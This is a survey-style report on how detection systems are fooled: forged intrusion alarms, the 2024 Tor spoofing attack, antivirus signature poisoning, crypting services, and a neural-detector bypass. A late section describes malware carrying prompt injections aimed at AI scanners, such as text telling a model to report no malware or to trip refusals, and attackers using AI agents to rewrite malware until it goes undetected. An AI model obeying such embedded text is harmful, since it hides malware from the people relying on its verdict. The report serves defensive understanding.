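In March 2001 Coretez Giovanni, of the US company Endeavor Systems, announced a program called Stick. It built harmless packets to match Snort's published signatures and gave them random source addresses. Giovanni's *Fun with Packets* describes the target as the people who handle alerts, because organisations hire just enough of them for a normal load. Stick set off more than 450 alarms in two seconds. At that rate, the 9,900 forged alerts in the example would take 44 seconds.

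The flood also overloaded the detectors. In an announcement that Joe Klemencic (2001) reposted in *Statefull inspection on IDS*, Giovanni reported that Snort used all of its computer's processing power and began dropping packets. RealSecure, a commercial detector made by Internet Security Systems (ISS), failed two seconds after the attack began. A detector in that state can miss a real attack.

These were Giovanni's own tests, but ISS took the problem seriously enough to issue two fixes, according to a news report reposted in *IDS Stress Test Utility called 'Stick'* (2001). Snort's creator, Martin Roesch, was unimpressed. In *Patch for stick* (2001), he wrote that ISS had stopped the crash but probably hadn't made RealSecure check whether a packet belonged to a real connection. He thought the fix more likely looked for telltale features of Stick's packets, such as fixed header values. He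 was guessing, since ISS kept its code secret. Snort's code was public, so attackers could have studied a similar fix in Snort and easily got around it.

A similar program called Snot appeared around the same time. Patton and colleagues had built another, which could imitate almost all of Snort's signatures, but they kept it private. They found it "difficult to say" whether real attackers were already using the method. None of these accounts identifies an intruder who used a flood of alerts to cover a break-in.

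### Ignoring attacks without a connection

Stick worked because many detectors judged each packet separately to save time. They raised an alarm for a TCP packet even if it belonged to no existing connection, though the target would normally have ignored such a packet.

Roesch added connection tracking to Snort specifically to defeat Stick and Snot, as he explained in a message quoted by Thomas Nilsen (2001) in *Stream4 and other stuff*. With the right option on, Snort raises alarms about TCP traffic only if the two computers have completed the opening exchange or have otherwise communicated in both directions. The feature came out in July 2001 with Snort 1.8, which Roesch (2001) announced in *Snort 1.8 released*.

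Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003), in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, tested how well this worked. Snot could trigger the correct alert for only 528 of 1,212 signatures in a newer version of Snort, so they wrote a more capable program. It could reliably trigger 949 signatures, which fell into three groups according to the protocol they covered:

| Protocol | Signatures triggered without tracking | Signatures triggered with tracking |
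|---|---|---|
| TCP | 739 | 0 |
| UDP | 130 | 130 |
| ICMP | 80 | 80 |

Tracking eliminated 78% of the false alarms. It didn't help with UDP and ICMP, which have no opening exchange. For example, a computer that looks up website addresses for the public has to accept single UDP packets from strangers. Tracking was also off by default in the version of Snort that Mutz and colleagues tested. An attacker can still cause TCP alarms by making real connections, but this requires a computer that can receive the replies, and the defender can block that computer's address.

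The researchers also tested Net Prowler, a commercial detector from Symantec. It raised alarms for only about 11% of the forged attacks, probably because it had no signatures for most of them. When the researchers sent it seven real attacks, it detected only two.

The tests also led to a way to hide a serious attack behind a false alarm about a minor one. Snort reported only the first signature that a packet matched, so when Mutz and colleagues added the signature of a minor attack to a serious one, Snort reported only the minor attack. An analyst working through the most severe alerts first might never have reached that alert. The next major version of Snort chose between matching signatures differently, but the researchers thought a similar trick could still work.

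### The attack on Tor in 2024

In the best-documented real case, attackers forged packets to get servers in the Tor network shut down. Tor has thousands of these servers, called relays, many of them run by volunteers. It hides who is visiting a website by passing the traffic through several of them.

In October 2024 someone began sending connection requests with the forged source addresses of Tor servers to computers across the internet. The requests were for remote login, a service intruders often look for. Detectors recorded them as hostile scans, and some networks automatically emailed complaints to the companies hosting the Tor servers.

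Gus (2024) of the Tor Project reports in *Defending the Tor network* that the complaints started on 20 October. The first concerned the directory authorities, which maintain the list of relays. The attacker then concentrated on relays that pass traffic only within Tor and so had no reason to contact strangers' computers. Hosting companies such as OVH and Hetzner received complaints about these relays.

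In the mailing-list discussion *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (2024), Ralph Seichter, who ran a relay, reported receiving a complaint through Hetzner about only nine connection attempts over two days. An operator called Marie reported losing servers at the hosting company IONOS. Another participant put the number at ten, two of which had come back. Marie thought that having about 13 of the company's cheapest servers might also have looked like abuse. Another host closed a relay without contacting its owner.

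Some relays went offline without any action by the host. One operator shut down four relays at Hetzner to avoid losing the account, even though the servers showed no sign of a break-in (*Hetzner abuse complaints on port 22*, 2024).

Pierre Bourdon, another operator, searched his server for malware after a complaint and found none. He then noticed that strangers' computers were sending the server replies to connection requests it had never made. His relays in two other countries were receiving the same kind of replies, which suggested that someone was forging their addresses. He published his findings and reported in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* (2024) that Hetzner's legal team had read them. He also asked network operators to disregard complaints from the company Watchdog Cyber Defense in *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"*. The company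 later acknowledged the need for a quick way to identify forged addresses, according to a message on the relay operators' list (2024).

A forged address hides where a packet came from, so finding the source means tracing the packet through the networks that carried it. *Someone is attacking Tor right now* (2024) reproduces a post by Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise, who wrote that he and several partners were trying to "triangulate the true origin of this traffic". On 7 November the Tor Project announced that the source had been found and shut down. It did not explain how the source was traced or who was responsible, and readers of Gus's announcement on Tor's forum complained about this.

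One network operator reported more forged packets on 9 November, then none. Complaints kept arriving for several days, at least partly because hosting companies were still working through old ones. Roger Dingledine of the Tor Project warned that the attack could return, because it requires only one hosting company that lets customers send packets with any source address.

Gus wrote that the attack took a few relays offline temporarily and had no effect on Tor's users. But he told the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a group of investigative journalists, that it had shut down between 50 and 150 relays. OCCRP's *Unknown hackers crashed the darknet during the US election* reports that some users lost access, though it gives no measurements. The network has thousands of relays, so losing even 150 would not justify the word "crashed" in that headline.

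The motive is also unclear. The attackers wrote on a blog that they wanted to punish people who distribute child sexual abuse material. Morris doubted this and guessed that they wanted to disrupt Tor around the US election on 5 November. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, saw little reason why anyone trying to influence that election would attack Tor.

The method may be older than this case. Another network operator who replied to Bourdon's plea said people had sold the method on forums a couple of years earlier as a way to get a victim's internet service suspended.

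The detectors in the Tor case correctly recorded incoming connection requests, but the networks mistakenly treated the source address as proof of who had sent them. Networks could avoid this mistake by complaining only about completed connections, as Snort does with tracking on. They would then report fewer genuine scans, since scanners often don't complete connections either.

### Detectors that write their own signatures

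Forged traffic can do longer-lasting damage if a detector learns from it. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, can spread faster than people can write signatures for it. Researchers therefore built systems that collect suspicious traffic, find strings that keep appearing in it, and turn them into signatures. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted these systems.

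Suppose such a system writes a signature for any string that appears in at least 90% of suspicious connections and almost never in normal traffic. It has collected 100 copies of a worm, all containing the same string. If the attacker adds 20 suspicious-looking decoys without that string, the string appears in only 83% of the suspicious connections, and the system writes no signature for it.

An attacker can also make the system block legitimate traffic. If every decoy contains the address of a shop's payment page, the system may write a signature for that address and cut off the shop's customers. Testing each new signature on a sample of normal traffic would prevent this for an existing page, but not for one that opens later, because its address would not be in the sample.

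Axelsson lists another risk, that an attacker will train an anomaly detector to accept hostile activity as normal. Giovanni describes a similar problem in an early detector from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its operators learned to distrust its statistical scores once an intrusion was under way, because the detector gradually began to score the attack as normal. This shows that the weakness occurred in real use, but not that anyone exploited it on purpose.

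There seems to be no documented case of a real attacker poisoning a system that generates network signatures. The Tor attacker got legitimate servers shut down without misleading a learning system, because some hosting companies acted directly on the forged addresses.

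## How are harmless files made to look like viruses?

An intrusion detector usually raises an alarm and leaves the decision to a person. Antivirus scanners, however, often automatically delete a file that contains a virus's signature, or move it into quarantine, where other programs can't open it. An attacker who can get such a signature into a harmless file may therefore be able to make the victim's scanner remove that file.

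### Why a few bytes are enough

*Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues, 2017) describes two common kinds of antivirus signature. A byte pattern is a sequence of bytes that the scanner searches for in each file. A hash is a number calculated from a whole file or a large section of it. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so a harmless file has practically no chance of matching one. But a slightly altered copy of the virus won't match either, so vendors also use byte patterns, which can detect a whole family of related viruses.

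Many byte patterns come from compressed data or from the list of system functions that a program uses, although ideally they would come from the part of the virus that does the damage. Some scanners also accept a match anywhere in any file, without checking whether the surrounding bytes could do anything.

Even a short pattern almost never turns up by accident. At any given position in random data, the chance of finding a particular sequence of 16 bytes is 1 in 256<sup>16</sup>, or about 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. But this gives no protection against somebody who deliberately copies the pattern into a harmless file.

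### The Stoned virus in Bitcoin's records

Stoned is a virus from 1987 that displayed the message "Your PC is now Stoned". In May 2014 a user reported that Microsoft's free scanner, Security Essentials, had detected it in Bitcoin's files. Bitcoin's full software stores the blockchain, a record of every transaction, so a few bytes in one payment end up on thousands of computers.

The Register's *Bitcoin blockchain allegedly infected by ancient 'Stoned' virus* (2014) guessed that the match was an accident. The blockchain was then about 19 gigabytes long, and a particular 16-byte pattern has about a 1 in 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> chance of appearing in that much random data.

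In *Stoned Bitcoin* (2014), the security researcher Didier Stevens found that the real cause was virus signatures, which somebody had put in the space where a payment names its recipient. Two transactions contained about 100 signatures of old viruses, including Stoned, and Stevens traced six more of the same kind. All eight dated from 3 and 4 April 2014, a day or two after an anonymous post had explained the idea and listed signatures for more than 400 malicious programs. None contained a working virus, and Stevens concluded that the sender wanted to cause as many false alarms as possible.

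When Stevens submitted one of the transactions to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of scanners, 16 scanners flagged it. Only 5 flagged the larger block of transactions that contained it, so some scanners evidently checked for more than the pattern.

Virus scanners had flagged Bitcoin's files before the Stoned report. The Bitcoin Core developers' discussion *SAV reported bitcoind infected w Silly.218, crashed bitcoind (likely false positive)* (2014) begins on 19 April with a user whose Symantec scanner had deleted one of Bitcoin's files and crashed the program. Five days later, PedroSwift's *Bitcoin core causing virus report?* (2014) described Microsoft's scanner flagging a similar file as another old virus, Azusa.

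According to one Bitcoin developer, scanners skipped files larger than 32 megabytes, and Bitcoin kept the blockchain in 128-megabyte files. The scanners interfered with a set of smaller files, an index that the program needs to check new payments. The developers' record therefore contradicts Blockworks' *Bitcoin gets Stoned*, which says that users lost their whole copy of the blockchain.

Users could rebuild the index from the blockchain, which took hours. One user's scanner wrecked the index again during the rebuild. Setting the scanner to ignore Bitcoin's folder solved the problem, but real malware could then hide there, and one user with a company laptop wasn't allowed to change the scanner's settings. Nobody in the discussion reported losing money. It isn't known how many people were affected or who the sender was.

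Microsoft soon stopped its scanner from flagging the blockchain, and the scanner could still detect the real virus, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *DOS/STONED incident*. But dozens of other vendors might have had the same old signatures, and nobody can remove a transaction from the blockchain. Bitcoin's developers therefore changed their own software. *Obfuscate chainstate* (jamesob, 2015) made it scramble the index with a random key before saving it and unscramble it when needed. Each computer has a different key, because if they all shared one, an attacker could plant bytes that turned into a signature once scrambled.

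A volunteer who had had the problem tested the fix. The scanner flagged neither the scrambled files nor the volunteer's old, unscrambled ones, so the test didn't show whether scrambling made any difference. The developers adopted the fix anyway in October 2015.

The blockchain files themselves stayed unscrambled for years. In *blockstorage*, maflcko (2023) proposed scrambling them too, to keep scanners from deleting or quarantining them. Bitcoin Core has done this by default since *Release 28.0* (2024). Older versions can't read the scrambled files, as one user reported in Bitcoin Core's *v27 node thinks my v28 / master block database is corrupted* (2024).

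### When vendors copy each other

An attacker may be able to get vendors to write a new signature for a harmless file instead of imitating an existing one. New malware appears too fast for any vendor to examine it all by hand, so vendors share suspicious files and check each other's verdicts, often through VirusTotal.

Agreement between scanners is good evidence only if they reach their verdicts independently. Suppose two scanners each wrongly flag 1 clean file in 100. If their mistakes are independent, they will both flag only 1 clean file in 10,000. If the second scanner copies the first, its verdict adds no evidence, and they will both flag 1 clean file in 100.

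A German computer magazine tested how much antivirus companies copied each other's detections. It created a clean file, asked the Russian company Kaspersky Lab to flag it falsely, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky Lab repeated the experiment and presented it to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes how the company created 20 clean files, falsely flagged 10 of them, and uploaded all 20. Ten days later, other companies were flagging all 10, as many as 14 of them flagging the same file.

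Kaspersky Lab blamed cheap product tests. Testers often used hundreds of thousands of files without checking each one, so a vendor that passed a clean file could lose points because its competitors had flagged the file. The company admitted that some matches in its experiment probably came from other scanners' own overcautious rules. ESET, a competitor, called the experiment "a little suspect" in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) and pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files.

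Boris Sharov, head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test. Dr.Web gave a testing laboratory slightly altered clean files and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at first, and half of all the products did a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them.

### The altered files of 2012 and 2013

The files in these experiments were useless, so scanners did no harm by deleting them. Someone then started doing the same kind of thing with software that people needed.

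On 7 March 2013 Microsoft's scanner began to flag three harmless programs, including installation software for a Brother printer. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct it. In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder (2013) attributed the mistake to an attack on the company's automated systems. On 6 March somebody had fed those systems hundreds of clean files with fragments of virus signatures added.

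The added fragments made the altered files look malicious, so Microsoft's system automatically wrote signatures for them. But it based at least one signature on a part of the file that the attacker hadn't changed. The scanner then flagged the genuine program too, because it contained the same part.

This attack used poisoning to cause false alarms. The attacks on systems that write network signatures seem to have been carried out only in the laboratory, but this one targeted a working antivirus product and affected hundreds of thousands of people.

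Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, counted about 300 altered clean files between 6 March and 12 April. From 29 April they found about 2,000 more files, which contained junk instead of real programs and seemed designed to probe the signatures for weaknesses. The sender used Tor to stay anonymous. Two such files were in the collection that the testing laboratory AV-Test used to grade antivirus products that August, so a product could have earned credit for flagging them. Microsoft also looked for signs that someone had used its scanner against a chosen victim, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

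Other companies described similar attacks. AVG's former technology chief recalled about four waves of doctored files a year for four years, ending in early 2013. Avast found a large range of altered network drivers. Kaspersky Lab said it had been a victim too. In November 2012 its scanner flagged genuine software from the gaming service Steam and two other internet services, QQ and Mail.ru. The company said it had received several dozen altered copies of these programs over the previous months and classed them as malicious. When the owners released updates, the new versions were similar enough to the altered copies that the scanner flagged them too.

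An earlier hint appears in AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test August 2010* (2010), which reported that some of the data that vendors shared seemed to be "poisoned with lot of clean files". AV-Comparatives removed those clean files from its tests.

### The accusations against Kaspersky Lab

Joseph Menn's Reuters article *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (August 2015) reported that two former Kaspersky Lab employees had accused the company of such attacks. They said it had tried for more than ten years to make competitors' scanners flag important files, most actively between 2009 and 2013. Microsoft, AVG and Avast were among the alleged targets. The former employees also said that researchers had spent weeks or months at a time on the work, and that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks to punish companies he thought were copying his software.

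Both accusers were anonymous and declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters said it had no evidence connecting Kaspersky Lab to the false alarms about printer software, according to iTnews' version of the report, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Dennis Batchelder of Microsoft had told his staff not to try to identify the culprit.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign against competitors and said its only experiment was the public one. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, called the report a mixture of facts and "pure fiction". He wrote that antivirus companies had met privately in 2013 to discuss the attacks but had not found out who was responsible. Some suspected an antivirus vendor, while others suspected malware authors who were studying scanners to get past them. Avast's chief operating officer also suspected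 malware authors, though he thought they were doing it for fun.

Two weeks later, Reuters' *Kaspersky allegedly threatened to 'rub out' rival, email claims* (2015) described emails that Eugene Kaspersky had allegedly written in 2009. In one, he wanted to "smack" AVG with false alarms. Another claimed that a similar trick had worked against a competitor in China in 2002 or 2003. A former Kaspersky Lab employee identified the competitor as Jiangmin, and a Chinese expert who had worked with both companies said Kaspersky Lab had planted false detections for Jiangmin to copy. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be genuine. Reuters noted that the emails did not confirm an attack on AVG.

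Microsoft's account establishes that the 2013 attack happened and harmed customers, but nobody has publicly established who did it. The emails, if genuine, would show that Eugene Kaspersky had considered such attacks and believed one had worked in China, but they are not evidence about the printer software. The 2010 experiment shows that the company understood the weakness, but so did everyone who had read about it. Kaspersky Lab's claim to have been a victim is hard to check because the company declined to give Reuters copies of the altered files.

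### Using a scanner against its owner's data

Wressnegger and colleagues studied whether an outsider could work out a scanner's signatures and use them against chosen files. They tested four commercial products and ClamAV, a free scanner, on 9,969 malicious files that all five could detect. The researchers worked out signatures from the scanners' responses, without access to the commercial companies' code. They then put the byte patterns they had found into harmless programs:

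| Scanner | Byte patterns inferred | Patterns that made the scanner flag a harmless program |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 377 | 95% |
| Product 2 | 255 | 89% |
| Product 3 | 69 | 94% |
| Product 4 | 93 | 58% |
| Product 5 | 353 | 23% |

The researchers didn't name the commercial products. Product 5 seems to have usually checked whether a pattern appeared in a plausible place, and it didn't flag most of the planted patterns.

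Altering a file directly requires access to the victim's computer, and an attacker with that access could just delete the file. The researchers therefore looked for files that a stranger can add text to remotely. Many programs store what they receive from strangers in the same file as their other data. In one demonstration, ClamAV removed a log of failed logins, which would have hidden an attempt to guess passwords. In another, a single email could make a commercial scanner quarantine or delete the recipient's whole inbox. In the third, a web page made another commercial scanner block the file where a browser stored its logins, so the user had to log in again.

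These were demonstrations on the researchers' own computers, and the first works only if the owner has set ClamAV to delete or quarantine what it finds. Using different antivirus products on the mail server and the desktop can make this attack easier. Only about 5% of the inferred signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's, so the server's scanner would probably let through an email that the desktop scanner would flag.

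### Making signatures harder to imitate

Longer signatures are harder to imitate. The Bitcoin sender had only 20 bytes per recipient, so an unbroken pattern of 21 bytes would not have fitted. Emails have no such limit, so for them it helps more to tie a signature to a type of file or a position within it. Antivirus software then won't flag an inbox for containing a pattern from a virus that infects programs. But malware authors can evade a stricter signature with smaller changes.

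Vendors also keep lists of trusted files and test new signatures on them before release. Such a list could include popular printer software, but Sharov admitted that no vendor can collect every clean file. A list of files that stay the same also doesn't help with an inbox or a log that changes every day.

After the 2013 attack, Microsoft taught its system to recognise altered clean files and changed one type of signature to require a match on a stronger hash. It also wanted companies that shared a file to vouch for where it came from. AVG's former technology chief said the bad files stopped after the company added special filters and improved its scanner. Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 vendors were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking, and that false alarms had become much less of a problem. Independent testers still measure false alarms, most recently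 in the September 2026 edition of AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Tests*, and this testing gives vendors a reason not to flag every file their competitors flag.

Other software can limit the damage by storing each piece of data from strangers in its own file. When Wressnegger and colleagues wrote their paper, Apple's mail program stored each email this way, so a scanner that flagged one message would have removed only that message. This is impractical for a log, which would need a separate file for every line.

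## How does malware pass for a harmless file?

Malware authors need to remove the signature that antivirus software looks for while keeping the program working. This is often easy, because many different sequences of bytes can produce the same behaviour and a signature matches only one of them.

Suppose a scanner searches files for the word "attack". A malware author could store each letter as the next one in the alphabet, which turns the word into "buubdl", and add a short routine that shifts the letters back when the program starts. The file no longer contains "attack", but the program does what it did before. If a vendor writes a signature for "buubdl", the author can shift by two letters and get "cvvcem". The vendor could list all 25 possible shifts, but malware can also scramble itself with a 16-byte key, which has too many possible values to list.

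The unscrambling routine can't itself be scrambled, because the computer has to be able to run it, so an antivirus vendor can write a signature for the routine instead. To avoid detection, the malware's author can vary the routine, or the whole program, by replacing instructions with equivalent ones. For example, one copy might add four to a number where another adds two twice. Malware that changes only its encoding is called polymorphic. Akamai's *AI Malware* uses the term "metamorphic" for malware that rewrites its own code in each new copy.

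Polymorphic code was already familiar in 2006, when Fogla and colleagues tested their disguised network attacks. Attackers have since been able to buy the disguise as a service.

### Testing malware before release

"Crypting" services use software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. Customers can't tell by looking at a crypted file whether the disguise works, so other services scan it with many antivirus products and report which ones detect it.

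If one crypted copy in ten gets past all the relevant scanners, an attacker who sends out copies untested will fail nine times in ten. By testing first, the attacker can find a copy that gets through after ten tries on average and send only that one, which will work at least until vendors update their scanners to detect it.

VirusTotal is a poor place for an attacker to run such tests because, like other legitimate scanning services, it shares the files it receives with antivirus companies. The scanning service Scan4You promised its users anonymity and said it would not share their files. In 2018 a US court sentenced its operator, Ruslans Bondars of Riga, to 14 years in prison. According to the US Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, the service ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and had at least thousands of users. Trend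 Micro, a security company that began studying the service in 2012, reports that it went offline only in May 2017, after the arrests of Bondars and a second suspect.

One Scan4You customer tested malware that then stole about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States, along with about 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, which infected over 11 million computers and led to more than $500 million in fraud losses. The developer built Scan4You into the Citadel toolkit so that Citadel users could test their malware without visiting Scan4You's website.

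These records show that malware tested at Scan4You went on to do serious damage, but not how much of that damage depended on the tests. The court put the total loss at $20.5 billion, about 26 times the losses attributed to those two customers. The Department of Justice did not explain how the court reached that figure.

On 27 May 2025, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck, which is another testing service, and three crypting sites connected with it. Investigators had bought services undercover to confirm that the sites were meant for crime, according to the US Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. Dutch police called AVCheck one of the largest services of its kind. Court filings quoted in The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* link one of the crypting sites, Cryptor.biz, to the criminals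 behind Ryuk, a program that encrypts victims' files for ransom. The FBI linked the site to at least 37 other investigations in 29 of its field offices.

Neither account gives the number of customers. The Record reports that crypting services cost $15 to $1,000, depending on how many tests the customer wants. Even the top price is tiny compared with the losses in the Scan4You case.

### Adding harmless content to fool a learned detector

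A detector that learns from examples doesn't depend on one fixed pattern, so re-encoding a few bytes may not be enough to fool it. Cylance, an antivirus company owned by BlackBerry, sold a product that used a neural network to classify programs. In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that someone could get well-known malware past the product by adding text from a trusted program to the end of the file, without changing the malicious code.

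The trusted program was a popular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance had put some of the game's files on a list of acceptable programs, perhaps because the detector kept raising false alarms about them. The detector therefore treated the game's text as strong evidence that a file was harmless, even when that text appeared at the end of a virus.

Adding good words to spam exploits the same weakness in spam filters. Cylance's detector seems to have relied on the game much as Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter relied on its strongest words. The attack is more convenient with files, because nobody sees text added to the end of a program and the computer never runs it, while an email's recipient may notice a strange paragraph.

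Estimates of the success rate differ. Skylight's account in the AI Incident Database gives 100% for the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported rate at about 85% and says Cylance got 50% in its own tests. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, because even at 50% it would take only a few attempts to find malware that got through.

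Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, points out that Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass", but issued a fix within three days and installed it on customers' computers automatically. The fix removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence on the score.

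The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop Skylight's text from working and to make similar tricks harder to find. It also thought the remaining features "almost certainly" gave attackers enough room to evade the model. It based this on image recognition, where researchers had repeatedly fooled similar models. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits attackers more. It advised vendors to keep using signatures and hand-written rules alongside learned models.

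Skylight tested a deployed product, so its work shows that criminals could have used the method, but not that any did. Real attackers have since used harmless filler. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that intruders with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of inactive or irrelevant code, which a language model had probably written. LONGSTREAM's code, for example, included 32 separate checks for whether the computer was on daylight saving time. Google did not measure whether the filler helped the programs avoid detection.

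### Malware that addresses AI scanners

Some security tools now ask a language model what suspicious code does, which exposes them to prompt injection. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) analyses a sample that somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Its author, who named it Skynet, included a passage telling any language model that read the code to abandon its task and report finding no malware.

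Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the passage and continued their analysis. Skynet was also unfinished and printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone, so it may have been an experiment. Dark Reading's *And Now Malware That Tells AI to Ignore It?* (2025) called it the first known malware of this kind.

By November 2025 Google had found FRUITSHELL, a program with similar passages, in real operations. In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its own network with comments meant to persuade an AI scanner that the scripts were harmless. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes a test in which the company's researchers added such comments to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and had seven models judge them.

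A modest number of comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Very large numbers of comments worked less well because the repetition looked suspicious. File size mattered far more than persuasive comments. With or without comments, the models detected only 12% to 18% of the largest files, which had a few malicious lines among a mass of ordinary library code.

Cloudflare also found that detection fell to 53% when the comments made up a very small share of the file, and attributed this to subtle persuasion. File size may be a better explanation, since the same number of comments makes up a smaller share of a bigger file.

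Other attackers try to cut the model's analysis short by opening the file with text on a subject that language models refuse to discuss. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that a separate safety layer may then cut off the model's response before it reaches the malicious code. The malware gets through if the scanner allows any file without a verdict.

In September 2026 ESET reported this trick in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. ESET named it GuardBreaker. ITmedia's article on GuardBreaker adds cases from public collections of reusable code. One package repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the model's text limit before it reached the malicious part. Google has linked the refusal trick to the criminal group TeamPCP, according to *גוגל*, an article from the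 Israeli news site ynet.

The methods are also spreading. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos traced one passage of text aimed at AI scanners to an instructor who taught simulated attacks. The passage appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed real-world use.

These reports are good evidence that attackers now expect AI scanners, but they don't measure how many scanners the real samples fooled. The refusal trick is easy to counter, because a scanner can treat a refusal as a reason to look more closely. ESET also advises companies never to let a single model decide alone. Pattern matching and rules about behaviour, which treat the forbidden text like any other bytes, still work on such files, as Schneier (2026) notes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*.

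### Malware that a language model rewrites

A language model can also do the work of a crypting service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a program that prompted Google's model, Gemini, to rewrite the program's code to avoid antivirus software. One variant was meant to replace its entire code every hour. If that worked, a signature based on the old code might no longer detect the program an hour later.

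Google found that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's computer or network, and its author had switched off the function that updated its code. Unlike older self-changing malware, it depended on an outside company for its disguises, which let Google disable the accounts and other resources behind it.

The developer of PROMPTFLUX helped to expose it by uploading versions to VirusTotal, probably to check whether scanners detected them. Scan4You's customers paid to keep this kind of test private. Google found PROMPTFLUX by searching VirusTotal for programs that contacted Gemini, and watched the developer upload new versions, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). The developer of HONESTCUE may have made the same mistake. HONESTCUE requested the code of its second stage from Gemini and ran it in memory without saving a file for a scanner to check. Google Threat Intelligence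 Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that a single VirusTotal user submitted the samples, possibly to test them against antivirus software.

Attackers seem to have got further by keeping the AI out of the malware and using it to build new versions. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had set up AI agents to watch whether security products detected their tools. When one did, the agents identified the parts responsible, changed them, rebuilt the malware and sent it out again, until the new version went undetected. The attackers used the rebuilt tools in real attacks, including phishing. Antipov (2026), in *Касперский нашёл вредонос?*, a Russian news article, summarises the findings, which cover activity from December 2025 to August 2026. (The headline mentions Kaspersky, but Anthropic did not name the security products involved.)

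This removes most of the human labour from the old cycle of crypting and testing. When a new signature came out, the attacker used to have to investigate, rewrite the malware and test it again. Anthropic thinks attackers could now, at least in theory, change their tools faster than vendors can release signatures.

It is harder to tell whether any of this has led to more infected computers. Anthropic found that rebuilt malware escaped detection in real attacks, but did not establish how many more victims it reached than the previous version would have. That would require comparing infections per attempt with and without the rewriting, and Google's and Anthropic's accounts describe methods and incidents instead.

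Google's overall assessment changed during 2026. In February it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experimental AI malware. In September it described "a gradual maturation of tradecraft" and had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) was subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". The subtitle refers to AI agents in attacks generally, so it doesn't show whether self-rewriting malware infects more people.

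### Judging what a program does

Malware still has to steal the passwords or encrypt the files, however often its bytes change. Vendors therefore also judge programs by what they do. A sandbox runs a suspicious file on an isolated computer and records its actions. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors programs on the user's computer and can stop one that suddenly starts encrypting hundreds of documents. A detector based only on behaviour would not be affected by the scrambled code or the video game's text.

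However, malware can avoid harmful actions while it is being observed. Skynet looked for signs that it was running on a virtual computer, which most sandboxes use, and UAC-0099 has checked for programs that analysts use. The SolarWinds back door also stayed inactive for up to two weeks, far longer than a sandbox could spend on every file.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors a program for as long as it runs, so its designers don't have to guess how long to wait for harmful behaviour. But it can detect that behaviour only once it has begun, and some harmless programs do the same things. A backup program reads every document on a computer, and a support tool lets a technician control the computer remotely. A strict EDR system will interrupt such programs, but making it less strict gives malware more time to act.

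Attackers can also test malware against EDR before using it. In June 2026 the security company Sophos described a private laboratory that it linked to an active ransomware group. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), one virtual computer ran Sophos's product, another ran CrowdStrike's and a third, for comparison, had no EDR. AI agents collected published research on evasion, prepared experiments and reported the results, with one agent setting rules for the rest.

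The agents built nearly 80 modules and reported that almost all of them worked after some revision. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* notes that the recorded test results did not clearly support that claim, and that people still reviewed the work at each stage. Sophos's software detected at least some of the malware, and its alerts about malicious files in a testing folder led the company to discover the laboratory.

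## Where have fake fingerprints been used?
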